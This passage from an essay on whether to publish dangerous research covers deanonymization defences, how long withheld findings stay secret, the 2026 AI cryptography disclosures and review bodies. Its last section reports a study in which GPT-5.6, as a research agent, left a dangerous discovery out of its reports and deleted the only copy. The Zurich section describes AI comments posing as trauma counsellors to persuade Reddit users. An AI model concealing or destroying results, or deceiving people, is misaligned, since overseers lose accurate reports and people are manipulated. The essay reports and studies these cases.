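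The most useful response has come from researchers who design defences. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tests a program called AURA on the 53 identifiable Anthropic interviews. AURA looks for details that could identify the speaker, masks them, and writes vaguer replacements that keep as much meaning as possible. The researchers then used three models to try to identify the speakers.

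| Protection applied to the 53 interviews | Speakers identified, depending on the model | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Standard software that masks names, places and similar items | 26 to 40 | 96% |
| An earlier language-model anonymiser by Staab and colleagues | 10 to 12 | 66% |
| AURA, in the versions that look for details specific to each interview | 0 to 7 | 72% to 76% |

AURA works much better than standard redaction, though researchers lose about a quarter of the information they might want. Li and colleagues released its code, an example of what Shevlane and Dafoe call giving a release a "defensive bias". But some of that knowledge could also help attackers, because AURA has to search for identifying details before it can hide them. Li and colleagues don't guarantee that it will work against stronger models. AURA can protect unpublished interviews, but not forum posts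 from ten years ago.

### Weighing added harm against avoided harm

A simple inequality shows how these factors combine. Let B be the number of people whom attackers would expose if the paper never appeared, and E the number of extra people they would expose because of it. Let f be the share of all these exposures that defenders prevent because they read the paper. Publication reduces the total when

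f × (B + E) > E

The left side is the harm avoided, and the right side is the harm added. All the numbers in the table are assumed.

| What the researchers release | B | E | f | Exposures avoided | Exposures added | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The finding, with an outline of the method | 6,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 1,400 | 1,000 | 400 fewer |
| The same, but defences are weak | 6,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 350 | 1,000 | 650 more |
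| The same, with weak defences, but most attackers already know the method | 6,000 | 100 | 5% | 305 | 100 | 205 fewer |
| The finding and working code | 6,000 | 3,000 | 25% | 2,250 | 3,000 | 750 more |

The code row assumes that a working program helps defenders a little and unskilled attackers a lot. Defenders would have to prevent a third of all exposures to offset the ones that publication adds. If publication added only 100, preventing fewer than 2% would be enough. The researchers' case for publishing therefore depends heavily on their claim that attackers already have this capability.

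For deanonymization, the evidence supports publishing the finding and the defences while withholding a working attack. The surveillance cases suggest that the finding alone gives the most capable attackers little help, and AURA shows that defenders can use the finding to protect new datasets. The weakest part of this argument is the value of f, which may be close to zero for old posts. Anthropic's response to Li also shows that a defender may do very little even when a remedy is available.

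The inequality also counts every exposure equally, even though a dissident identified by the police may go to prison and a film fan may only be embarrassed. If a paper mostly helped stalkers while the defences mostly stopped advertisers, 1,000 added exposures could do far more harm than 1,400 prevented ones.

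## How long does a withheld finding stay secret?

Researchers who publish a finding but withhold the working attack are counting on nobody else building it soon. Withholding it helps only if defenders finish their work before the attack gets out. Secrecy can end when another group makes the same discovery, someone rebuilds the work from a partial description, someone leaks it, or its holder releases it.

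A secret that several groups could discover does not last long. Let n be the number of outside groups able to make the discovery, d the chance that any one of them makes it in a given month, and l the monthly chance of a leak. The chance that the secret survives for t months is

(1 − d)^(n × t) × (1 − l)^t

Suppose, for illustration, that four groups each have a 3% chance per month of discovering a withheld finding, and that the finding has a 2% chance per month of leaking. If these risks stay constant, it has a 43% chance of staying secret for six months and an 18% chance of staying secret for a year. In AI, the chance of discovery probably rises as models improve.

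### Independent discovery

Cryptographers have sometimes kept discoveries secret for years. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised the encryption system now known as RSA. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found it independently in 1977 and published it. GCHQ did not acknowledge Cocks's work until 1997.

IBM kept a powerful attack on ciphers secret for about 16 years. By 1974, the team designing the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for American government and business, knew of the attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. IBM built the cipher to resist it and, after talks with the US National Security Agency, said nothing about it. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack and published it around 1990. The silence protected users of IBM's cipher because the defence was already in place. Other designers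 had no warning, and some of their ciphers turned out to be weak against the attack.

Few people outside government worked on cryptography in the 1970s, so these intervals are a poor guide to how long a secret lasts when several companies can use strong models on the same problem.

### Replication from a partial description: GPT-2

On 22 August 2019, about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and while it was still withholding the full model, the Brown University students Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published their own full-size version. They used roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google gave them free.

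OpenAI and a University of Washington team had together published most of what the students needed, though each had held something back. OpenAI's paper described the model's design and how the company had chosen its training text, which came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The students gathered similar pages and adapted the code of Grover, a fake news generator that the Washington team had built to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover as another partial release, in which the team published its code but at first gave the larger models only to researchers who asked by email.

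Gokaslan and Cohen wanted to show that a malicious group could easily replicate GPT-2, which would make partial publication futile. They showed that two capable students with donated computing could do it, but not that a spammer would have found the money or the skill. Once they published their weights, a spammer no longer had to replicate the model. Still, there was a delay of six months, although OpenAI's critics thought it was unnecessary.

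Replication gets cheaper with time. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reproduced the full-size GPT-2 in a day on one rented machine for $672.

### Leaks: LLaMA

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. The restriction lasted seven days, until someone posted a link on the forum 4chan on 3 March that let anyone download the weights. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smallest model on a laptop. In July Meta made the next version, Llama 2, available for anyone to download.

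Meta had given every approved researcher a complete copy, so one leak was enough to end the secrecy. If each person with a copy has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, a secret shared among 20 people has a 90% chance of surviving, but one shared among 1,000 has less than a 1% chance. Vetting lowers the risk from each person, but approving many people can easily cancel that benefit. Structured access avoids this risk, although someone may still steal the weights.

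### How soon open models catch up

Even a secret that nobody leaks may not last, because groups with weaker models keep improving them. Estimates of how far open-weight and Chinese models trail the leading American ones vary widely. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at about three months in 2025. In December 2026, a source told Reuters that some estimates put Chinese models 90 days behind, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the investor Nic Carter's estimate that Chinese open-weight models will make the same cryptographic discoveries in six to nine months, though Mowshowitz's own guess is closer to 12.

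General lags only roughly predict when someone else will make a particular discovery. The cryptographic findings came from unreleased models, which may be well ahead of the public models that testers compare, so repeating them could take longer than those lags suggest. But a rival who knows that a discovery exists can concentrate on finding it, which could shorten the time.

### The cryptographic findings of 2026

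The secret behind the December warnings was kept for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the leading AI companies and the Trump administration had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and another federal body that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. They had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

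Hints reached the press before any official announcement. On 30 November The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's models on mathematics that might break cryptography. He warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to the extract from the report in int08h (2026), *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*.

Two days later the NSA told the owners of national security systems, which include classified and military networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. In a press release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. It called these discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat". The same day the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices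 said in a joint statement that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call to migrate.

The Financial Times reported Anthropic's and OpenAI's role on 3 December, and the companies confirmed it two days later. They did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and strengthened safeguards to stop those models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

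The two laboratories found weaknesses independently, which is strong evidence that others could find weaknesses of this kind. It is weaker evidence that a particular weakness will soon stop being secret, because the laboratories have not said whether they found the same one. The time between the two discoveries would be the best available clue to how long the secret might last, but outsiders cannot calculate it without the dates.

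### Conflicting signals

The announcements left engineers and investors to work out what was wrong. Most of their guesses were about elliptic-curve cryptography, which many websites use to agree on secret keys and prove their identity. Its security depends on how hard it is to work backwards from a public key to the private key that produced it.

On the day of the NSA's announcement, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, examined which algorithms the agency had told operators to look for. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, which the American standards agency NIST approved, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. RSA and a larger curve, P-384, might still serve as a stopgap.

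Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, read the same list and was less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance had already preferred P-384 and long RSA keys, so he would have expected the same choices even without a new attack. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that the NSA never said the listed algorithms were broken or weakened.

Other people had been briefed or knew someone who had. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his firm had been told about something serious and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. On 3 December Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Soghoian (2026) collects these reactions in *Silence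 at NIST, Panic on X*.

Some of the official signals may be compatible. Cryptographers call a system broken when someone finds an attack that needs substantially less computation than its designers promised, even if nobody has the computing power to carry it out. Breaking P-256 should take about 2^128 steps. The table shows how long different attacks would take on an imaginary machine that performs a billion billion steps a second.

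| Steps needed to find one key | Time |
|---|---|
| 2^128, as expected for P-256 | 11 trillion years |
| 2^100 | 40,000 years |
| 2^80 | Two weeks |

An attack that took 2^100 steps would be a major discovery but not an immediate danger. It would still be a good reason to hurry, because cryptographers often improve an attack once they know it is possible. Nobody outside the briefed group knows which row, if any, resembles the real finding.

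Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince* that bitcoin, which uses a different 256-bit elliptic curve, was at a two-year low on 3 December. The same day, four wallets that had been inactive since the currency's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer, more secure addresses. Reuters attributed the fall in price to the government's announcement. If Reuters was right, a warning that named no algorithm still cost people money, including some whose holdings may not be at risk.

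The companies withheld the method, but their warning and the NSA's guidance gave rivals a plausible place to look. On the morning before Anthropic and OpenAI issued their statement, Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, was already considering what the rumours would mean for 256-bit curves. The guesses may be wrong, but if they are right, the target stayed secret for less than a day after the official warning.

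### Why a replacement makes withholding more useful

Withholding works better for cryptographic findings than for trait inference because vulnerable cryptography can be replaced. NIST has published post-quantum standards, and the companies that run browsers, cloud services and phones can install them for billions of people. Each month of secrecy leaves fewer systems exposed, and the companies could publish the method once most systems have switched. People can't replace their faces or old forum posts this way, so no migration will make a deanonymization tool safe to release.

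The planned dates suggest that many organisations will not finish before rivals catch up.

| Systems | Planned date for post-quantum encryption |
|---|---|
| New equipment for US national security systems | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |
| Important US federal systems: agreeing on secret keys | 2030 |
| Important US federal systems: digital signatures, which prove who sent something | 2031 |
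| Remaining US federal systems | 2035 |

An executive order that President Trump signed in June set the federal deadlines from 2030 onwards. If rivals need 12 months to find the weakness, Anthropic and OpenAI should finish in time, but an agency that works to those deadlines will be years late. NIST said on 3 December that it would soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the older standards. Google and Mozilla have also brought their plans forward.

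Even a fast migration does not protect everything. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple test for this problem, with quantum computers in mind. Let M be the time needed to replace the encryption, L the time for which messages must stay private, and S the time before an adversary can break the old system. Messages sent up to the day of the change are safe only if

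M + L < S

Suppose a company needs seven months to switch and an adversary needs 12 months to find the attack. A business plan that must stay private for three months is safe, since 7 + 3 is less than 12. But a medical record that must stay private for 20 years is still at risk even if the company switches tomorrow, because an adversary may already have a copy of the encrypted file. Withholding the finding can only delay the harm to such records.

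Rushing an upgrade is also risky. Soghoian fears it would happen without the years of planning that preceded the year 2000, when programmers had to fix software that stored years as two digits. A botched upgrade could take important systems offline. Bitcoin is especially difficult to upgrade because no company can update every wallet, and owners who have lost their keys cannot move their coins.

Post-quantum encryption may also need replacing one day. On 30 November Anthropic published research describing a new attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. The attack would require a quantum computer far beyond any that exists, but Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Engineers can hedge by combining old and new encryption so that an attacker has to break both.

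### Stopping the research as well

Pausing research is a stronger measure than withholding findings, because a laboratory that withholds what it has found can keep looking for more. According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the NSA's request, Anthropic from October and Google from November. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. A pause removes that danger for results the laboratories have not yet produced.

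Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure when defenders need time to prepare, but she objects to slowing discovery. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that mathematical discoveries will not stay within national borders or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making them. Encryption also earns trust by surviving attempts to break it, and a pause stops the people who would report the weaknesses they find. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, although her argument does not depend on that.

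In their statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument but did not mention that they had paused their own research. Reuters reported the pause the next day.

Mowshowitz supports letting the government decide, and estimates that a pause gains between a few months and a year or two. But defenders lose advance notice of what will break and when. Models also keep improving during the pause, so several discoveries could follow quickly once somebody resumes the work. He expects that if China made a breakthrough first, it would use it quietly for espionage. If so, a lack of visible attacks would be poor evidence that the finding was still secret.

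Goldwasser's argument is persuasive against a long pause. It is weaker against a pause of a few months, if laboratories cannot yet protect their results from theft and engineers use the time to install the new standards. It is hardly an argument against withholding a method already found, and she accepts that withholding one may be necessary.

### Checking a claim without seeing the method

Withholding a method also makes it hard for other experts to check the claim, as happened with the botulinum toxin sequence. In 2026 an engineer who cannot yet install post-quantum encryption has to choose between conflicting guesses. Valsorda's reading suggests that RSA might be adequate for now, while Prince advised people to assume that RSA is affected.

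Experts can assess a finding much faster when they can read it, as Anthropic's lattice research shows. The company shared the research with the government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing it. Within days, outside cryptographers had judged it interesting but no threat to encryption in use. That same week, experts discussing the withheld findings were comparing lists of algorithms and anonymous tips.

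Trusted reviewers can help confirm that a withheld finding is real. Constantin reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the Financial Times that the discovery was "new" and "valid". His statement makes it unlikely that the companies' claim is empty. But the NSA had briefed the British agency, and Soghoian writes that much of the cryptographic community distrusts the NSA. He also understands that experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy. A verdict from independent academics who had examined the work would be more convincing, even if they could publish only one sentence.

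A laboratory could also publish a cryptographic hash of its paper, a short string computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. When the laboratory later released the paper, anyone could use the hash to confirm that the text had existed on the earlier date. This would establish what the laboratory knew and when, but not whether the findings were correct.

A public challenge would test the laboratory's claim. Outsiders could generate a public key, and the laboratory would return the matching private key, which anyone can check in moments. If the attack still takes too much computation to run on full-size keys, the laboratory could break smaller ones faster than known methods allow. However, a method that works on small keys might not work on larger ones. Attackers would also learn from the results how powerful the method is.

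A zero-knowledge proof, an idea Goldwasser and two colleagues introduced in 1985, is more precise. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. Your friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You say whether they have changed places. If you couldn't see a difference, you would have to guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. Your friend becomes convinced but never learns which ball is which colour.

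In March 2026 Google's quantum researchers used this kind of proof for an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves. They estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits, could carry it out in minutes. No existing machine has nearly that many, but earlier estimates were much higher. The researchers withheld the circuit, the exact sequence of operations an attacker would need, and published a proof that it was of the stated size and had given correct answers on randomly chosen test inputs.

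The proof covers the circuit but not the whole estimate of how many qubits are needed. That number also depends on how often the hardware makes errors and how engineers correct them, and other researchers have to judge those factors in the ordinary way.

A similar technique might work for the findings of December 2026. In 2024 researchers at Stanford built a system called zkPi, which lets someone prove they have a valid computer-checked proof of a theorem without revealing the proof. A laboratory could use such a system if it had a rigorous proof that its attack works within a certain number of steps. Many attacks on encryption rest partly on unproven assumptions, and for those the laboratory would need tests like Google's.

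Either approach hides the method but requires the laboratory to state its exact claim. To prove that it can break P-256 in 2^100 steps, a laboratory would have to publish the curve's name and the number of steps. Anthropic and OpenAI have so far disclosed neither.

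## Who should decide?

Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government about what to disclose, but most researchers with a dangerous finding can publish it without asking anyone. If several teams have the same finding, the team least worried about it decides whether it becomes public.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. They assume that every team wants what is best for everyone and is as likely to overestimate the benefit of publishing as to underestimate it. Harmful findings still come out too often, because only one team needs to publish and the most optimistic team will.

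Let p be the chance that a team wrongly judges a harmful publication to be safe, and N the number of teams. If the teams judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose ten teams each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all ten avoid this mistake is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. If the teams voted instead, a majority would almost never make the same mistake.

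| Number of teams | Chance that at least one wrongly publishes | Chance that a majority wrongly votes to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.015% |

Real teams read the same papers and often have similar training, so their mistakes overlap. If all ten teams always made the same mistakes, the risk would be 10% whether they voted or acted alone.

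The unilateralist's curse matters most when the decision is close, because teams are less likely to overlook a greater harm. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each team's estimate of a publication's value is the true value plus a random error. If the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), there is about an even chance that at least one of four teams will publish.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives the hydrogen bomb as a historical example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* then pieced the mechanism together and published it, because they thought secrecy shielded nuclear policy from public scrutiny. Similarly, the horsepox paper was published after two journals had declined it, because only one had to accept.

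### Remedies and the danger of a veto

Teams could share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, but this works badly for a dangerous finding. Describing it to other teams may be the step in dispute, and a team may not know who else has the finding.

A team can also correct its own judgement without talking to anyone. The highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth, so careful bidders offer less than their own estimate. A research team can likewise ask how good publication would be if every other team had considered the same finding and decided not to publish. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high a team's estimate of the value of publishing should be before it publishes, assuming that the true value varies as much as the errors in teams' estimates. A team on its own should publish if its estimate is above zero. With two teams, each should publish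 only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four teams, at least 1.

The third remedy is for a team to keep its opinion but let the group decide. The team could follow an existing law or custom, hold a vote, or guess how a vote would go and act on that. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed after participants in a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines.

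The result of a vote also depends on who takes part. Counting only the teams able to publish tilts the vote towards publication, since it leaves out researchers who gave up a line of work because they thought it too dangerous. It also leaves out the people whom publication would affect. For the face studies, these would include gay people in countries that punish homosexuality, and nobody has a practical way to ask them. Organisations such as GLAAD can speak for some of them, but they too can misjudge the evidence, as GLAAD did when it flatly denied that the technology could work.

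If everyone must consent to publication, one mistaken objection can block a useful paper. Suppose a paper would do more good than harm, but ten bodies must approve it and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting. The paper then has about a 65% chance of being blocked. Giving more reviewers a veto reduces both harmful and useful publications, while a majority vote limits both mistaken approvals and mistaken rejections.

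Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not clear following the group would have improved history. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against the whole idea. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. They add that the curse may have helped when scholars were too deferential, but scientists now win prizes for being original and first. This reply is more convincing for machine learning researchers, who have strong reasons to publish quickly, than for a government official with a security clearance.

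Another response, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, points out that acting alone is not always a mistake. A team that allows for the chance that it is wrong, as the careful bidder does, largely avoids the curse.

### What ethics boards leave out

Most universities already have an ethics board that reviews research in advance, mainly to protect the people who take part in a study. Under American federal rules, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's results among its risks. The rules also exempt many studies that use only public information. A board can therefore approve a classifier of sexual orientation, or decide that it doesn't need review, without considering what a police force would do with it.

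The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and charities, adds that boards usually act before the research begins, not when its authors decide what to publish. A harmful study is best stopped before it begins, but at that point researchers may not know what they will find.

Many studies of social media may never reach an ethics board. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 review in which only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned an ethics board or anything similar, though some of the others may have been reviewed without mentioning it. Approval also does not guarantee that the people studied will accept the work. Minna Lyons of Liverpool John Moores University and her colleagues had ethical approval for a paper but retracted it after complaints from the community concerned.

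### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested whether language models could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView. Users of this Reddit forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that shifts their view. The researchers posted AI-written comments without telling anyone.

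Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the experiment. In the first, the models were given only the user's post. In the second, another model first read the user's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, and a model chose the winner by comparing them in pairs.

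Comments based on the inferred traits earned deltas 18% of the time, compared with 17% for comments based on the post alone, 9% for the third version, and about 3% for human comments. The 95% confidence intervals for the first two versions overlap almost completely (12% to 23% and 13% to 25%), so the experiment gives no good evidence that profiling people made the comments more persuasive. The draft also gives no measure of how often the inferred traits were right. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded 583 that were later deleted, which may have distorted all these rates.

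The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the researchers had also told the model that the users had consented. The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless.

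The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and obey Reddit's rules, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The researchers ignored that advice by posting undisclosed AI comments, which the forum banned, although their draft states that the committee approved the study. According to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, the university said the committee's decisions were "not legally binding".

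Nobody accepted clear responsibility. The university told Swissinfo that the project was the researchers' own because the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began. Yet its ethics commission had given the lead researcher a formal warning. The forum's moderators quoted a reply in which the university also refused to try to block publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal.

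The researchers decided not to publish their paper in a journal after a public outcry and a threat of legal action from Reddit. By then their main results were already public, and Retraction Watch kept a copy of the draft online after the researchers removed theirs. The decision therefore did not keep the finding secret, but it may still discourage others from running such an experiment.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst of the University of Geneva describes what a committee should have asked. It should have asked whether the risk was no greater than in daily life, whether there was another way to answer the research question, whether the knowledge was worth waiving consent, and whether the researchers would tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. She would also have required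 the moderators' permission, as a researcher would ask a school before studying its pupils. But she admits she might not have foreseen a model posing as a trauma therapist.

Her questions would have protected the forum's users, but they would not have settled whether a propagandist could learn from the paper how to automate persuasion. The researchers wanted platforms to prepare for that danger. This is a reason to publish the work as a warning, but it does not explain why they had to deceive people who had come for an honest argument.

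The moderators objected to experimenting on users, and noted that OpenAI had instead tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. Research on downloaded posts avoids deception, but it can still include the profiling that a misuser would want to copy. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about that profiling, while most of the outcry was about deception. The university's committee has promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities. These changes should help in similar experiments, but they would not cover Staab and colleagues' study of inferring personal traits from old Reddit posts.

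Stanford University has tried to fill the gap with a second panel. Since 2020, researchers seeking grants from the university's AI institute have had to describe their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them. The institute releases the money only after the panel finishes its review. In a survey of researchers from the first year, more than half said the process had influenced the design of their project. These are self-reports, but they suggest that advice can change a study if it arrives early and funding depends on the review.

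### Conferences

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which can set conditions for accepting a paper. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits. It said it would not reject a paper solely because of this statement, but could reject one over serious ethical concerns. Researchers whose work was purely theoretical could write that they foresaw no consequences for society.

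In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read a sample of broader impact statements and found that authors differed in how specific and certain they were. In *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded that such a requirement needs clear guidance, the right incentives and open discussion. Neither study tested whether writing a statement led anyone to change an experiment or withhold a model, so the requirement's effect on behaviour is unknown.

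NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement in 2021 and introduced a checklist. In the 2025 version, authors reported whether they had discussed harms to society and what safeguards they had put in place for data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors could answer "no" and explain why, but NeurIPS rejected papers that left out the checklist. It did not normally reject a paper just because its authors withheld their code. Reviewers worried about a paper could ask for a separate ethics review, which informed the final decision.

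USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, went further for 2026 by requiring authors to add an appendix explaining whom the research and its publication might harm, how they had reduced the harm and why they had gone ahead. In a second appendix, authors had to list the data and code others would need to evaluate the work, and justify withholding any of it. Under this rule, Lermen and colleagues would have had to justify withholding their deanonymization agent. The rule is sensible because it allows secrecy for a good reason but makes it harder to use safety as an excuse for hiding weak results.

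Conferences have little power over work that can be published without their approval. Many researchers post a paper online before they submit it, and it stays online if the conference rejects it. Companies can also announce a finding on their own websites, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the cryptographic weaknesses.

### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

The Partnership on AI asked people in the field about these problems and found no agreement. Some researchers thought the consequences of their work were outside their job, while others felt responsible but did not know what to do. The Partnership's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations, two for each of three groups.

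| Who should act | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | Report more about the work and its possible consequences; make discussion of consequences normal |
| Research leaders | Review consequences earlier in a project; praise researchers who identify harms |
| Conferences and journals | Make engagement with consequences part of peer review; set up a separate review for risky papers |

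Under the first recommendation, authors would state what is new in a paper, explain why they did the work, discuss its consequences, and report how much computing power they used. Explaining the motive matters especially for research that predicts human characteristics, because reviewers cannot weigh a risk against a benefit that nobody has described. Authors need not foresee every consequence, since the aim is to give them practice at thinking about harm.

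Conferences have adopted rules much like the last two recommendations, but this is weak evidence that the Partnership persuaded them. NeurIPS already had ethics reviewers in 2020, and it announced its checklist in March 2021, two months before the recommendations appeared. USENIX Security could draw on computer security's long debate about disclosure. It is harder to check whether research leaders have followed the recommendations for them, since laboratories rarely publish their internal reviews.

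The Partnership on AI had also suggested a pool of experts, bound by confidentiality agreements, who could advise any team on a difficult publication decision. The protein-design researchers did something similar in biology when they consulted experts and set up an access committee, but they credited computer security for the approach. No such panel serves machine learning as a whole. One would be most useful to small teams, which cannot consult the NSA or hire their own reviewers.

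When organizations set their own publication rules, one organization's rules can undermine another's. The Partnership imagines a company that delays a release to work on safeguards while a competitor launches a similar system without them. In a second case, a team withholds its training data for safety, and a conference rejects its paper because all data must be public. In a third, a team withholds part of its work, but a student reconstructs that part, as happened with GPT-2. Shared rules would help in all three cases, but only if most of the field followed them.

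When there is no vendor to fix a danger, a researcher may reveal it by looking for someone who can help. Anyone can claim to be working on a defence, so the researcher must check who is asking for details, and those turned away may complain of gatekeeping.

### What European law bans

The European Union's AI Act bans selling or using some biometric inference systems in the EU but leaves researchers free to publish papers explaining how they work. The ban, which took effect in February 2025, covers systems that sort individuals by biometric data, such as facial images, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

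Under the Act's research exemption, a European university could repeat Wang and Kosinski's study without breaking the ban, provided it used the classifier solely for science. It would still have to comply with data protection law, which gives special protection to information about a person's sexual orientation or political opinions. The exemption would not cover a company that used the university's classifier to screen job applicants.

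Releasing a model's weights is a harder case. The Act's rules on placing a system on the market apply to commercial activity, even when the supplier charges nothing. A university that posts weights for other researchers may fall outside those rules, while a firm that gives the same weights to its customers probably would not. The law thus gives researchers little guidance on releasing weights, the kind of release where a mistake is hardest to reverse.

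The ban has other gaps, which make it more likely to deter an employer in Paris than a foreign police force or a jealous former partner. It allows some sorting of biometric data in law enforcement, and it mostly doesn't apply to private individuals who use a tool for purely personal reasons. It doesn't cover inferences from ordinary forum posts, because the text of a post is not biometric data. It also can't stop a government outside the EU from scanning its own citizens.

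Even so, banning the use of a classifier has an advantage over banning the paper about it, because researchers can still warn people while the law punishes companies that deploy it. A funding ban like the American one in biology can prevent the warning too.

### When a model makes the discovery

Every arrangement so far assumes that a person learns of the finding and then decides what to do with it. But an AI system doing research could hide a finding before anyone knows it exists. *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tests whether models would do this.

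The researchers told each model that it was an autonomous research agent that had made and verified a discovery in mathematics, biology or physics. It had to report its progress to an organisation, along with two or three routine findings. They did not describe the discovery as dangerous. In one version, for example, they said only that the model had proved a fast way to factor large numbers, and the model had to work out that this would break much of today's encryption. They tested eight main findings in each field, five of which were dual-use.

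When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was told that the reports often leaked to the military, it left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of the episodes, it also deleted the finding. In one mathematics episode, it deleted the only copy of a factoring proof and reported only the ordinary findings. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 rarely deleted the finding, and they always disclosed the deletion when they did.

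The set-up was artificial in ways that favoured withholding. The models were given the discoveries in a prompt and had not worked for them. Kezin and colleagues told the models that no human could make the discovery in a lifetime, so a model had reason to think that deleting it would keep it secret for a very long time. Researchers can seldom be that sure about a real finding, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's separate cryptographic discoveries suggest. The models could also send no message except the report, so they could not ask a colleague, warn the people who maintain encryption or release the claim without the method.

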